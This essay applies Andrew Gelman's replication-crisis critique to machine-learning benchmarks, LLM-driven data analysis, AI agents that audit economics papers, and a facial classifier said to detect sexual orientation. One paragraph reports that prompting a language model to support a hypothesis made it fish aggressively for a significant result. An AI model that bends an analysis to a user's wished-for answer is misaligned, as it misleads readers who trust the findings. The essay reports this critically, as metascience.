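# Andrew Gelman's replication-crisis critique applied to claims about AI

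## What Gelman's critique of published research says

Andrew Gelman is a professor of statistics and political science at Columbia University. For many years he has criticized published studies, often one paper at a time, on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, the statistician Dan Simpson and Bob Carpenter, who works on statistical computing, also post there under their own names, so an opinion on the blog is not necessarily Gelman's.

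Much of Gelman's criticism concerns the replication crisis, the discovery, mainly since about 2011, that many published findings in psychology and other fields fail when researchers repeat the study. His 2016 history of the episode, *What has happened down here is the winds have changed*, gives a prominent place to a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported nine experiments as evidence that college students had extrasensory perception. Few readers believed in the ESP, but it was worrying that Bem had followed the field's normal methods and that four trusted reviewers had let the paper through. Over the next few years, one respected finding after another failed to replicate. Gelman admits that he was slow to see the problem too, and that he once accepted without question a paper linking the name Dennis to becoming a dentist.

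Gelman explains how competent and mostly honest people filled journals with such results. His explanation is partly mathematical and partly about publicity, and he and others later applied it to machine learning.

### The garden of forking paths

Most of the studies in dispute relied on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, and many journals come close to requiring this for publication.

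On the way to a p-value, researchers make many defensible choices in collecting, cleaning and analysing the data: whom to exclude, which groups to combine, which outcome to look at. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn named these choices researcher degrees of freedom. The obvious fear is that someone tries one analysis after another until something crosses the line. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought that this was mostly the wrong thing to worry about. (Eric Loken is a specialist in research methods; the title comes from a story by Borges.) They separated four procedures, writing y for the data, T for the test and φ for the choices that go into it:

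1. **T(y)**: the researcher has one fixed test and applies it.
2. **T(y; φ)**: many tests are possible, but the researcher registers one set of choices before seeing the data.
3. **T(y; φ(y))**: the researcher runs a single test but chooses it in the light of the data, and would have run a different test on different data.
4. **T(y; φ_best(y))**: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, which is "fishing".

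Gelman and Loken claim that researchers commonly run a single data-dependent test and, when critics object, take this as an accusation of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they did only one analysis. That would be a full defence only if they had fixed all their choices in advance, and Gelman and Loken note that the researchers they criticised never said they had.

A researcher who honestly runs only one test can still be misled if the data guided the choice of test. Suppose a treatment does nothing. A researcher plots the results for men and for women, in groups of equal size, and tests only the sex that shows the bigger difference. That test will be significant whenever either group's result would have been, which for two independent groups happens 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time instead of the nominal 5%. With five subgroups to choose from, the figure is about 23%. The researcher may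 even have a good theoretical reason for the choice, but a flexible theory can justify either one. In Gelman and Loken's hypothetical study of how political context affects Democrats' and Republicans' performance on a mathematics test, an effect found only in men fits the idea that men are more ideological, and an effect found only in women fits the idea that women are more sensitive to context.

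A p-value depends on data sets that never occurred, so a researcher who relies on one has to be able to say how they would have analyzed those data sets. Critics can therefore fault a paper for analyses that its authors never ran, though Gelman and Loken concede that this looks paradoxical.

The evidence for forking paths in any given paper is indirect, because nobody can observe how a researcher would have analysed different data. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the edited version of the argument published in American Scientist, compares two papers from the 2013 volume of *Psychological Science*. Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Kristina Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation pushed single women towards Barack Obama and married women towards Mitt Romney. The two teams started from similar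 evolutionary stories and used similar surveys, but they excluded different women and counted different days as fertile. Both found statistically significant results, the first an overall effect and the second a difference between single and married women. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but the hypothesis still left open which shades count as red, which days count as fertile and whom to include.

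The cleanest check is to fix the analysis and collect new data. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this with their own finding that political extremists see shades of grey as closer to black or white. Based on the first result, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59. Gelman and Loken like this approach where new data are easy to collect, but they do not think preregistration can be a general rule. Economists studying financial crises cannot collect a new sample, and Gelman found some of his own best results, on rich and poor voters in rich and poor states, only after looking at the data many times.

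### Noisy measurement and exaggerated effects

Even a single test, fixed in advance, is unreliable if the measurement is noisy, meaning that its random error is large compared with any plausible effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed this in *Beyond Power Calculations*, using the ovulation and voting study.

Durante and colleagues had reported a 17-point difference in voting preference with a p-value of 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. Gelman and the biostatistician John Carlin then asked how large the true effect could reasonably be, and took the answer from outside the study. Obama's support had moved by only 7 points in total over the whole 2012 campaign, so they put 2 points at the upper end of what was plausible. Now imagine running the same study again and again with a true effect D = 2 and a standard error s = 8.1. The estimates scatter around 2, and one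 of them counts as significant only if it lies more than 1.96 × 8.1, or about 16 points, from zero. The chance of that is the study's power:

Power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)] + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term, for significant results in the right direction, is about 4.3%, and the second, for the wrong direction, is about 1.4%. Power is therefore about 6%, and about 24% of significant results have the wrong sign. The significant estimates average about 19 points in absolute value. Gelman and Carlin calculate that they overstate the size of the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average. They call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error and a wrong sign a type S (sign) error. Getting a significant result does not overcome the low power, because the design cannot produce a significant estimate smaller in magnitude than about eight times the true effect.

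The conclusion depends on the assumed effect of 2 points, and Gelman and Carlin say that finding a realistic value is the hardest part. If the true effect were 2.8 standard errors, power would be 80%, the standard that funders of medical trials often ask for. The exaggeration ratio would then be only 1.12, and estimates would almost never have the wrong sign.

Gelman and Loken say that multiple possible analyses matter much less when real differences and samples are large and measurement error and variation are small. Every study, including their own, involves some choices that depend on the data. They aim their criticism at papers that draw a strong conclusion from a p-value when the effects are probably small and the measurements poor.

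Noise and forking paths also reinforce each other, which is how Gelman now explains the survival of whole literatures built on very little evidence. In a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Should science stop worshiping statistical significance?* (March 2026), he described a team that reads of a 20-point effect and plans a study with 80% power to detect it. If the true effect is 2 points, the study's actual power is only about 6%. The team finds no effect but believes it should have, so it analyses the data a little differently, finds the effect, and adds another confirmation to the published record.

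In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, the psychologist Lakens (2025) called type S errors conceptually incoherent, arguing that they merely drop the possibility of a zero effect and otherwise reproduce familiar error rates. He also thought that other tools teach people about inflated effects better, and was surprised that Gelman described the type S and type M calculations as mainly "rhetorical" and not for his own routine use. Gelman replied below the post that he seldom selects results by significance, so he has little to correct, and that he still recommends the calculations to people who do. He also denied ever having written that they belong in every statistical analysis, although Lakens had quoted an early draft of the 2014 paper that proposes something very close to that as an ideal. Gelman's reply does not really address the charge of incoherence. But both men accept that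 selecting on significance inflates estimates, which is the only point in this dispute that the rest of Gelman's critique depends on.

Gelman thinks better calculations would not rescue these studies. In a June 2025 post, excerpted in *Andrew Gelman on the roles of theory and statistics in science* (2025), he argues that the fundamental problem is "bad substantive theory" and its poor connection to data. A theory that can explain an effect in either direction gives a researcher no reason to doubt a wild estimate.

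### TED-talk science

Some of these findings became famous. "TED-talk science" is a name for striking, simple findings that spread through talks, podcasts and news before anyone has checked them well. In *How did some of this goofy psychology research become so popular?*, Gelman asks why anyone outside psychology cared about them. One paper, later notorious for problems with its data, reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign a pledge at the top instead of the bottom. Even if true, that finding is minor and only about forms, yet this line of research brought fame to people who gave talks with titles like "How to change your behavior for the better".

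Gelman argues that publishing a narrow result in a journal earns its author a reputation for brilliance, which is then used to justify broad claims that the result never supported. He calls this a kind of transubstantiation. The broad claims can begin in the paper itself. The "power pose" article measured hormone levels and willingness to take risks, but its abstract ended by claiming that two one-minute poses let a person "instantly become more powerful", which the experiment had not measured. The findings also later failed to replicate. A newspaper essay asked whether a doctor's or an accountant's politics affect how people judge their skill, and said that its writers had run an experiment to find out, but participants in that experiment sorted abstract shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps".

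Gelman argues that journals and media outlets need more discoveries than science can supply. *Normative scientific conflict is unavoidable and should be welcomed* (Gelman, 2025) names the journals *Science* and *Nature*, the broadcaster NPR, and TED as always ready for the next success story, while progress in a mature field tends to be slow. The magazine *Pacific Standard* ran a daily column of new insights into human behaviour, which would require 365 insights a year. Gelman does not blame the media for every mistake. For example, a claim that rearranging a menu cuts what people eat at lunch by 28% would have deserved its publicity if it had been true. He also does not object to narrow studies, or to speculation that its author labels as such.

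### Criticism after publication

Publicity of this kind brings jobs, grants and speaking fees. Gelman (2017), in *Reputational incentives and post-publication review*, argues that if all the incentives are positive, they encourage sloppy work even from people who do not mean to be sloppy. Public criticism adds a negative incentive. Usually, referees argue over a paper in private, and once it is published, colleagues treat it as correct and consider public attacks rude. Gelman wants the arguments to continue in public. In the 2025 essay he proposes that journals post their referee reports, host criticism online next to the original article, and by default publish any serious attempt to replicate a paper they have printed and invite the original authors to respond. He does not expect these disputes to end in agreement.

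Gelman usually does not contact authors before writing about them. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he justified this by saying that people who are happy for strangers to share their paper with praise, without asking permission, should accept that strangers may also share it with complaints without asking.

The best-known objection to this kind of criticism came in 2016 from Susan Fiske, a psychologist at Princeton. In a column for the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, she complained of "methodological terrorists" who attack colleagues on social media and damage careers. Fiske thought criticism belonged mostly in private peer review, or at least in moderated exchanges. Gelman replied at length in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed*. He wrote that journals and authors often resist corrections so stubbornly that blogs have been the only workable place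 to publish them. On careers, he asked readers to remember the careful young researchers who lost jobs to rivals with flashier and sloppier papers. He also pointed out that Fiske's column named nobody, gave no checkable example, and had not been peer reviewed.

That answers the demand for privacy well, but it answers the charge of cruelty less well, since Gelman said in the same post that he knew little about the internal politics of psychology and would not go through Fiske's claims one by one. He does seem willing to accept the kind of criticism he gives others. In the 2026 interview he recalled a blogger's rude attack on his election maps. Much of it was wrong or irrelevant, but it exposed an estimate that 108% of New Hampshire's non-white voters had chosen Obama. He and a colleague spent three months improving the model, and he was delighted.

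Gelman's current views are milder than his reputation. He told Greenberg that he does not use p-values and that it would have been fine if nobody had invented them, but that they meet a real need. Without some threshold, a worthless study of ten people would come out positive half the time, and researchers would have a strong incentive to run more of them. He thinks journals could meet that need better by rejecting papers whose measurements are too noisy to answer the question. He declined to estimate how many social science papers are bad, because readers send him the bad ones. In recent work, he and his colleagues argue for a "qualified" optimism. They say that replication rates are low in parts of medicine and psychology, but that most results there point in the right direction, and that an effect that fails to reappear in one study may be real but vary between settings.

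## Forking paths in machine-learning research and in analysis by language models

Machine learning appears to avoid most of these problems because its data sets are large, its researchers seldom rely on p-values, and they normally test a model on examples it did not see in training. In supervised learning, the branch most relevant here, a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with their contents, and then predicts the labels of new ones. A typical paper introduces a method and shows that it beats the best earlier score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

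In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), including Gelman, compared machine-learning research with experimental social psychology, drawing on hundreds of papers about what goes wrong in each field. They found that most of psychology's errors have a counterpart in machine learning, though rarely an exact one. The title is a warning to researchers who borrow methods from the other field and assume that this makes their work rigorous.

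### Collecting the data

Psychologists rely on noisy measurements and flexible exclusion rules, and they may also adjust an experiment through pilot studies until its conditions differ clearly. Machine-learning researchers also make choices that depend on results. For example, they may filter a data set in a way that makes prediction easier, as when removing certain artefacts from a translation data set raises a model's accuracy. Both fields also use unrepresentative samples. Psychologists draw on university students, while machine-learning researchers use training sets with too few examples of some groups, which leads models to make more mistakes on those groups.

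Critics of psychology worry mostly about random measurement error, which a larger sample averages out, while critics of machine learning worry more often about systematic error. Their concern is construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. For example, a system meant to predict who will reoffend has to learn from a recorded stand-in such as rearrest, which may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and adding more records will not fix that. Hullman and colleagues link this emphasis to the purpose of the work, since psychologists mostly describe behaviour, while companies and governments use predictive models to make decisions about people.

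### Building and choosing the model

A psychologist who follows forking paths is in effect searching for statistical significance, while a machine-learning researcher is searching for a score that beats the previous best. In machine learning, the paths include the choice of random starting values, software, and hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, fixed before training. A team that tunes its own method carefully but leaves the older one on default settings can report an advantage even if its method is no better. The 2022 paper cites work in which enough tuning mostly eliminated the claimed differences among generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators.

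The typical psychologist Gelman and Loken describe ran only one analysis, whereas machine-learning researchers usually train many models and often don't report how many. Because those models were actually trained, the size of the resulting error is easier to work out than in the psychologist's case.

In a hypothetical test of 500 questions, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Suppose a team tries 20 configurations, all of them truly 80% accurate, and reports the best score. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 83.3%. The apparent improvement of 3.3 points would be entirely due to chance.

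In practice all 20 configurations answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together, and the scores differ less by chance. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the expected gain falls to about 2.4 points. A bigger test also reduces the gain, to about 0.75 points with 10,000 questions and independent errors. Better still, the team can choose the winner on one set of questions and then score it once on another.

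That remedy depends on keeping the training and test data separate. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training, which inflates its measured accuracy. Researchers can cause it by accident. In cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If the researcher uses a single round of cross-validation both to choose the settings and to estimate the error, the estimate will be too optimistic. Leakage can also occur if a preparation step uses the whole data set before the split, or if a forecasting model is trained on data from the future.

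Hullman and colleagues compare leakage to the psychologist's habit of choosing and judging a model on the same data. A noisy finding in psychology tends to disappear when someone repeats the study, but replication, the standard test in the replication crisis, can end up confirming a mistake caused by leakage. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, points out that a model that beats its rivals because of leakage can keep beating them every time someone reruns the comparison.

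Even a clean test set has limits. Machine learning seemed exempt from psychology's troubles partly because, in theory, a model can predict well without resembling the process that produced the data. But neural networks often learn shortcuts, such as relying on an image's colour and texture while ignoring the object's shape. Test images from the same source contain the same shortcuts, so a model can score well on them but may fail on images from elsewhere.

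### Reporting the result

Psychologists turn an experiment on a particular group of students into a statement about "people". In machine learning, the name of the task often inflates the claim. A model may do well on a "reading comprehension" benchmark without using the passage. Researchers also tend to report a single score with no measure of uncertainty. If they picked the best of many runs, that score describes the best case, not what a user should expect.

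Claims about benchmarks are also hard to refute. "Our model scored 91% on this data set" stays true whatever happens on other data, whereas a claim about human behaviour can fail in a new sample. Benchmark makers rarely describe the population their data came from well enough for anyone to draw a second sample. Hullman and colleagues report that in the few cases where researchers tried, the original claims no longer held. Many researchers also cannot afford the computing power to repeat work on the largest models.

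Even so, the authors are more hopeful about machine learning than about social psychology. When someone showed that changes invisible to the human eye could fool an image classifier, other researchers built models that were harder to fool. A field that rewards people for fixing exposed weaknesses has an advantage over one where they mostly defend the original finding.

This picture dates from 2022, when researchers still typically studied classifiers rather than chatbots. Some of the reporting problems have lasted. In a 2026 post, *Show me science*, Hullman complains that machine-learning papers often give no example of the task in the main text, so readers learn that a model improved at "detecting errors" without seeing an error it detected. She blames tight page limits and authors' reluctance to give reviewers more to criticize. This is her impression, not a count of papers.

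Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model detailed information about a real person and asking it to predict that person's survey answers. Early papers reported that the twins reproduced people's answers more than 80% as well as people reproduced their own. But as Hullman explains in another 2026 post, some of these papers used measures on which a model can do well just by predicting the average answer to each question. Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies to test whether the twins could predict which people would give higher answers than others. The correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged about 0.2, against 0.15 for models given only demographic facts and 0.08 for models given no personal information. Researchers working with language models thus still used measures that overstated performance, but the right comparison followed within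 a few years.

### When a language model does the analysis

A language model can also make the analytic choices. Hullman's 2024 post *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* began as a provocation for a workshop. Hullman asks the reader to imagine knowing little statistics and having three possible helpers: a program that follows fixed rules, a human consultant, and a language model acting as a consultant. The ways the rule-based program could fail are fairly easy to see. The consultant and the language model are both black boxes, but the consultant probably works from a smaller set of principles that one could ask about.

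Hullman suspects that people resist the idea because they fear more mindless analysis, in which a user pastes in data and gets back whatever method is most popular. Such analyses, once published, could then become training data for later models. She does not find this worry decisive, because many human errors come from failing to keep several possibilities in mind, and a model could be designed to keep track of assumptions and interrupt the analyst at the right moment. Several agents with access to different parts of the data might also prevent some leakage. Hullman reports no experiment in the post, and her main argument is that statisticians should get involved.

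By 2026 researchers had tested language models as data analysts, and Hullman reviews several of these experiments in her paper on AI review. Cui and Alexander found that language models given the same data and question can produce substantially different results, although other studies found less variation than among human analysts. The wording of the request also matters. Bertran and colleagues found that telling the model in capital letters to support the hypothesis led to aggressive fishing for a significant result. A user could get the desired answer this way and still truthfully say that the software chose the analysis.

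Trying another analysis now takes almost no effort. Economics papers commonly report about 50 checks of whether a result holds under different analysis choices. Fishman and Sekeres estimate from a formal model that it would now take about 7,000 checks to keep false discoveries at the old rate.

Language models make the problem easier to study in one way, because a model can be rerun on different data and a human researcher cannot. Anyone who has the prompt and the same version of the model can give it a thousand simulated data sets that contain no effect and count how often it reports one. That would measure the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, including every choice that depends on the data. It works only if the analyst publishes the prompt and names the model version.

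### Agents that replicate and review

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to check a paper against its own data: rerunning the original code, rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description alone, and testing whether the result holds under other reasonable analysis choices. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Hullman argues that AI agents have made it trivial to rerun code where the data are public, and nearly as easy to try alternative analyses. She expects agents to find many problems that human reviewers missed, and most of them to be real.

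Interpreting a multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices, is harder than running one. Hullman gave the coding agent Claude Code one of her own papers, a study of how well people label images when they see different displays of a model's uncertainty, and asked it to reproduce the results and then run a multiverse analysis. The agent was much faster than she or a graduate student would have been, but it summarized the results by reporting how often they were significant across the different versions. That number has no clear meaning, because the versions are not a random sample from anything. If 70% of them give a significant result, it does not follow that the finding is 70% likely to be true. Hullman, Gelman and the psychologist Julia Rohrer have written that a multiverse is a valuable tool for criticism but that people should not take it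 too seriously.

Conferences and journals may soon have little choice but to use AI review tools. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman mentions reports that submissions to one round of ACL, a conference on language processing, had grown from about 10,000 papers to more than 17,000. Overworked reviewers make noisier decisions, which gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers and hope for luck.

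Hullman accepts AI checks for plagiarism, fake citations or missing code. She objects when a conference treats preregistration, significance or successful replication as a general sign of good science, because authors will then work to pass the check and neglect theory and measurement. She tested two of these signals using a statistical model by Erik van Zwet, Gelman and Witold Więcek, fitted to a collection of psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was significant, or whether an exact replication succeeded, helped in deciding how strong the signal was relative to the noise, but not in deciding whether the effect had the right sign.

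Baumann and colleagues want to stop AI-generated reviews until someone shows that authors cannot game them. Hullman replies that authors can game any automated standard, so the designers of a check should state what it measures, what it misses and how authors are likely to respond. Hullman's proposal is less satisfying than a ban, but it seems right, given how many bad papers human referees have let through.

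### Two audits of economics

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 show how much the results of these checks depend on the way people run them. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected all 4,452 available replication packages (the data and code that authors deposit with an article) from five leading economics journals since 2000. Their workflow has a language model rerun the calculations, compare the output with the published numbers and test how sensitive the results are. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total. In a separate test on 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963.

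Brodeur and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (2026), had people check 110 recent articles and found much milder problems than these figures suggest. More than 85% of the published claims were reproducible. On reanalysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its original size.

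Much of the gap between the two projects may arise because Brodeur and colleagues counted claims, while Schwartz and colleagues counted articles with at least one discrepancy anywhere, including the appendix. Suppose an article contains 50 numbers and each has an independent 3% chance of failing to match. Then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of such articles would have at least one mismatch, even though 97% of the numbers would match on average. An estimate close to zero can also easily change by more than 100%. A flag is a reason to look at an article, but the number of flags is weak evidence of how many conclusions are wrong.

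Schwartz and colleagues say that their workflow does not aim to evaluate articles and that their work is still in progress. They call the workflow open-source, though as of September they had not yet released it publicly. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for the AI company Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

The other project, an anonymous website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, targets two Berkeley economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised it on the blog *Marginal Revolution* on 28 October, shortly before the American midterm elections. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited 138 papers, and a third agent tried to refute each problem they raised. The site lists 2,035 problems, of which 147 were serious enough to change a headline number. Among the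 larger errors with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should.

Kelkar (2026) wrote in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* in mid-November that the auditor had shared no data or code. Kelkar also teaches at Berkeley, but the complaint holds whichever side one takes. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether the agents were told to be hostile or how many versions of the audit came before the published one. The auditor's choices about both are researcher degrees of freedom.

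The 97% figure is especially weak evidence of bias. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's own headline claim, so it would mostly find reasons to weaken that claim. To show bias, the auditor would have needed to run the same agents with the same prompts on other economists' papers, preferably including some that reach opposite conclusions. The total also mixes mistakes with matters of judgement. For example, one problem listed for a Danish study of pensioners' savings is the assumption that the same people's savings would otherwise have looked the same ten years later. That assumption may be bad, but it is a matter of judgement rather than a mistake like a wrong sum.

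Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and said that researchers had examined the work for years, with the data and code in public. Past scrutiny is not much of a defence by Gelman's standards, since so many of the papers he criticises passed peer review, but the public data and code are a better one. Kelkar reports that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about cheap replication, thought the auditor's failure to make the audit replicable was reason enough to ignore it. That goes a little too far, because the site lists its complaints paper by paper and anyone can test individual complaints against the economists' own files, though nobody should quote the totals.

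### Machine-checked proofs

Some benchmark results already meet Gelman and Loken's condition for not worrying much about forking paths, which is a large difference measured well. On the 500-question test, choosing the best of 20 configurations might turn 80% into 83%, but it could not turn 40% into 80%. (Leakage could.)

Mathematical proof is a stronger case of the limit Gelman and Loken described, although they were writing about experiments and did not make this argument themselves. In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. AI systems produced proofs of this kind in 2026. Such a proof involves no sample or measurement error, and its result is not an estimate. If a system made 10,000 attempts and its owner published only the one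 that passed, that selection would ruin a p-value or a benchmark score. It would not affect a proof, because a wrong argument does not have a 5% chance of passing the checker by luck.

Hullman raises a different objection in *Science is not naturally aligned* (2026), where she argues that correct results are not enough for scientific progress if nobody can explain or defend them. She borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's thought experiment about a community whose members form true beliefs by reliable processes but can give no reasons for them. Brandom concludes that they do not have knowledge. Hullman grants that a machine check is itself a kind of reason to believe a result, but she worries about what happens to human judgement if people can no longer follow the arguments. This is a serious concern about the future of mathematics, but it does not affect whether the theorems are true.

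A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to settle, which is close to a question of construct validity. Statistical doubts return when someone makes a claim about the system that proved the theorem. "This system can solve open problems" is a claim about a success rate, and to judge it, a reader needs to know how many problems the system tried and how its owner chose them.

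## A neural network said to detect sexual orientation

Gelman has returned several times since 2017 to a study whose main problem is construct validity, not noise. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018) that a computer could tell gay people from straight people by photographs of their faces. *The Economist* put the study on its cover in September 2017, before the paper appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had also published Bem's ESP experiments.

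### Photographs, classifier and judges

Wang and Kosinski collected profile photographs from an unnamed dating website. They inferred sexual orientation from each user's gender and the gender of the partner the user was looking for. They kept only white Americans aged 18 to 35, left out bisexual people, and paid workers to check the users' stated genders. They then removed users at random until the gay and straight groups of each gender were about equal in size and similar in age. This left 35,326 photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women.

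Wang and Kosinski used an existing neural network, VGG-Face, which other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It converts a cropped photograph of a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these numbers and entered them into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate the probability that the person was gay. They trained only the regression to predict sexual orientation, and tested it on photographs that were not used to train it.

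With one photograph per person, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it reached 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges hired online reached 0.61 and 0.54. The paper concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading uses of data, argues that the comparison was unfair because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs and the judges had no practice. The judges may have seen the same beards, glasses and baseball caps as the computer without knowing how much weight to give each one.

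### What an AUC of 0.81 means

Gelman (2017), in *God, goons, and gays*, first joked that he could get 97% accuracy by guessing "straight" for everybody, then noticed that about half the people in the study were gay. The joke also confuses accuracy with AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random gay man above a random straight one. Calling everybody straight gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers, Kosinski and Wang, make the same mistake in an *Author Note* last updated in 2022, where they call the 0.91 an accuracy of 91% and concede that calling everyone straight would beat it, with about 93%.

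An AUC compares one gay man with one straight man, so it does not depend on how many of each are in the sample. If other men's photographs differed in the same way, the AUC would still be 0.81 in a population where few men are gay, but most of the men the classifier flagged could be straight. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. An AUC of 0.81 then allows a cut-off that classifies about 73% of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men, 400 of them gay, the classifier would flag about 290 gay men and 2,570 straight ones, so only about 10% of the flagged men would be gay.

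Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general formula. (Greggor Mattson is a sociologist at Oberlin College.) If p is the proportion of people who are gay, α the chance of classifying a gay person correctly and β the chance of classifying a straight person correctly, then:

Pr(gay | classified as gay) = pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)]

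If 4% of people are gay and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, then 27% of the people it labels gay are gay. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly before most of the people it labeled gay were gay.

A stricter cut-off raises the share of flagged men who are gay. Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, and of the top ten, nine would be. Gelman and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that the study's results do not suggest that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. On the normal-curve assumption, roughly six of the top ten would be gay even with the one-photograph classifier. A cut-off that strict would miss nearly all the gay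 men, but that might not matter to someone who wanted a short list of targets.

### Gaydar without its context

All of this assumes that photographs elsewhere resemble those on the website. Gelman and colleagues have a more basic objection about what the photographs measure. "Gaydar" is slang for an ability, mostly credited to gay people, to recognise one another from subtle signals such as voice, dress, posture, topics of conversation and the place where they meet. People who sent these signals often hoped that the rest of the population would not notice. A researcher who removes the signals, uses a sample that is half gay and asks for a yes-or-no answer from a cropped face has changed the task. Gelman and colleagues call this the fallacy of decontextualized measurement, in which researchers measure a social phenomenon as if they were testing for strep throat, and the missing context makes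 the result feel objective.

Sexual orientation covers identity, desire and behaviour, which do not always coincide, but the label recorded only whom the users of one website said they were looking for. The photographs also reflected how people chose to present themselves. In his own blog post in September 2017, Dan Simpson explained that gay men, himself included, tailor their photographs to the audience of each dating site. The researchers had speculated that gay men's faces looked brighter because testosterone darkens the skin, and Simpson suggested Instagram filters instead. He also complained that nobody could judge which gay men the sample represented, because the researchers would not name the website. Kosinski had said that they withheld the name to discourage copycats.

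These objections hold even if the reported AUC of 0.81 is correct and anyone can reproduce it. That result would show that men looking for men post different photographs from men looking for women, but not that the difference is in their facial bone structure. Gelman wrote in 2017 that samples from two different populations will always differ, and that with enough cases an algorithm can learn to separate them. He proposed "placebo control" studies, in which researchers would run the same program on photographs from two other groups, such as driver's licence holders in two states or users of two straight dating sites. If it separated those groups about as well, the 0.81 would be weak evidence of anything specific to sexual orientation.

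The paper went much further than its data. It claimed "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory, which traces homosexuality to hormone levels before birth and predicts more feminine faces in gay men and more masculine ones in lesbians, but the study measured no hormones. Gelman thought it fairer to call the results "not inconsistent" with the theory, which is a weaker claim because results can also be consistent with a false theory. In the *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang deny that the study was about the origins of sexual orientation, yet they offer its agreement with the hormone theory as evidence that the classifier is valid. This is circular, because they also use the classifier's results to support the theory.

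Kosinski and Wang make a stronger case about privacy. They say they wanted to warn people that widely used face-recognition software already produces numbers from which others can extract sexual orientation. For that warning, it matters little whether the prediction relies on a person's jaw or hairstyle. Gelman and colleagues did not reject the classification results, which they called interesting.

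But the study did not test the classifier on people who hide their orientation, who have the most to fear from it. The dating-site users in the study had stated whom they were looking for. For an outside check, the researchers used Facebook photographs of about 900 white men who said they were interested in men and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being Gay". These men were also open about their orientation. The classifier worked on their photographs too, though less well.

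### What the photographs give away

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for explanations that did not involve hormones. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore more makeup than gay women, and that gay people of both sexes were more likely to wear glasses. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions separated gay from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost exactly the neural network's score from one photograph. They also argued that the camera angle can change the apparent shape of a face.

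Kosinski and Wang cite two replications on independently collected data. Both confirm that such photographs contain a signal of sexual orientation, but neither provides much support for the biological interpretation.

The first is *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria (Leuner, 2019). Leuner rebuilt the classifier with 20,910 photographs and got an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so women were now easier to classify than men. The outline of the face, one of the best predictors in the original study, was among the worst in this one. Leuner then reduced each photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares, which removes the shape of every feature. A model trained on these grids still had an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

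Leuner also tested some of the rival explanations, and none was enough by itself to explain the results. The AUC for men barely changed when the gay and straight groups had equal shares of men with facial hair, or of men with glasses, and camera angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation.

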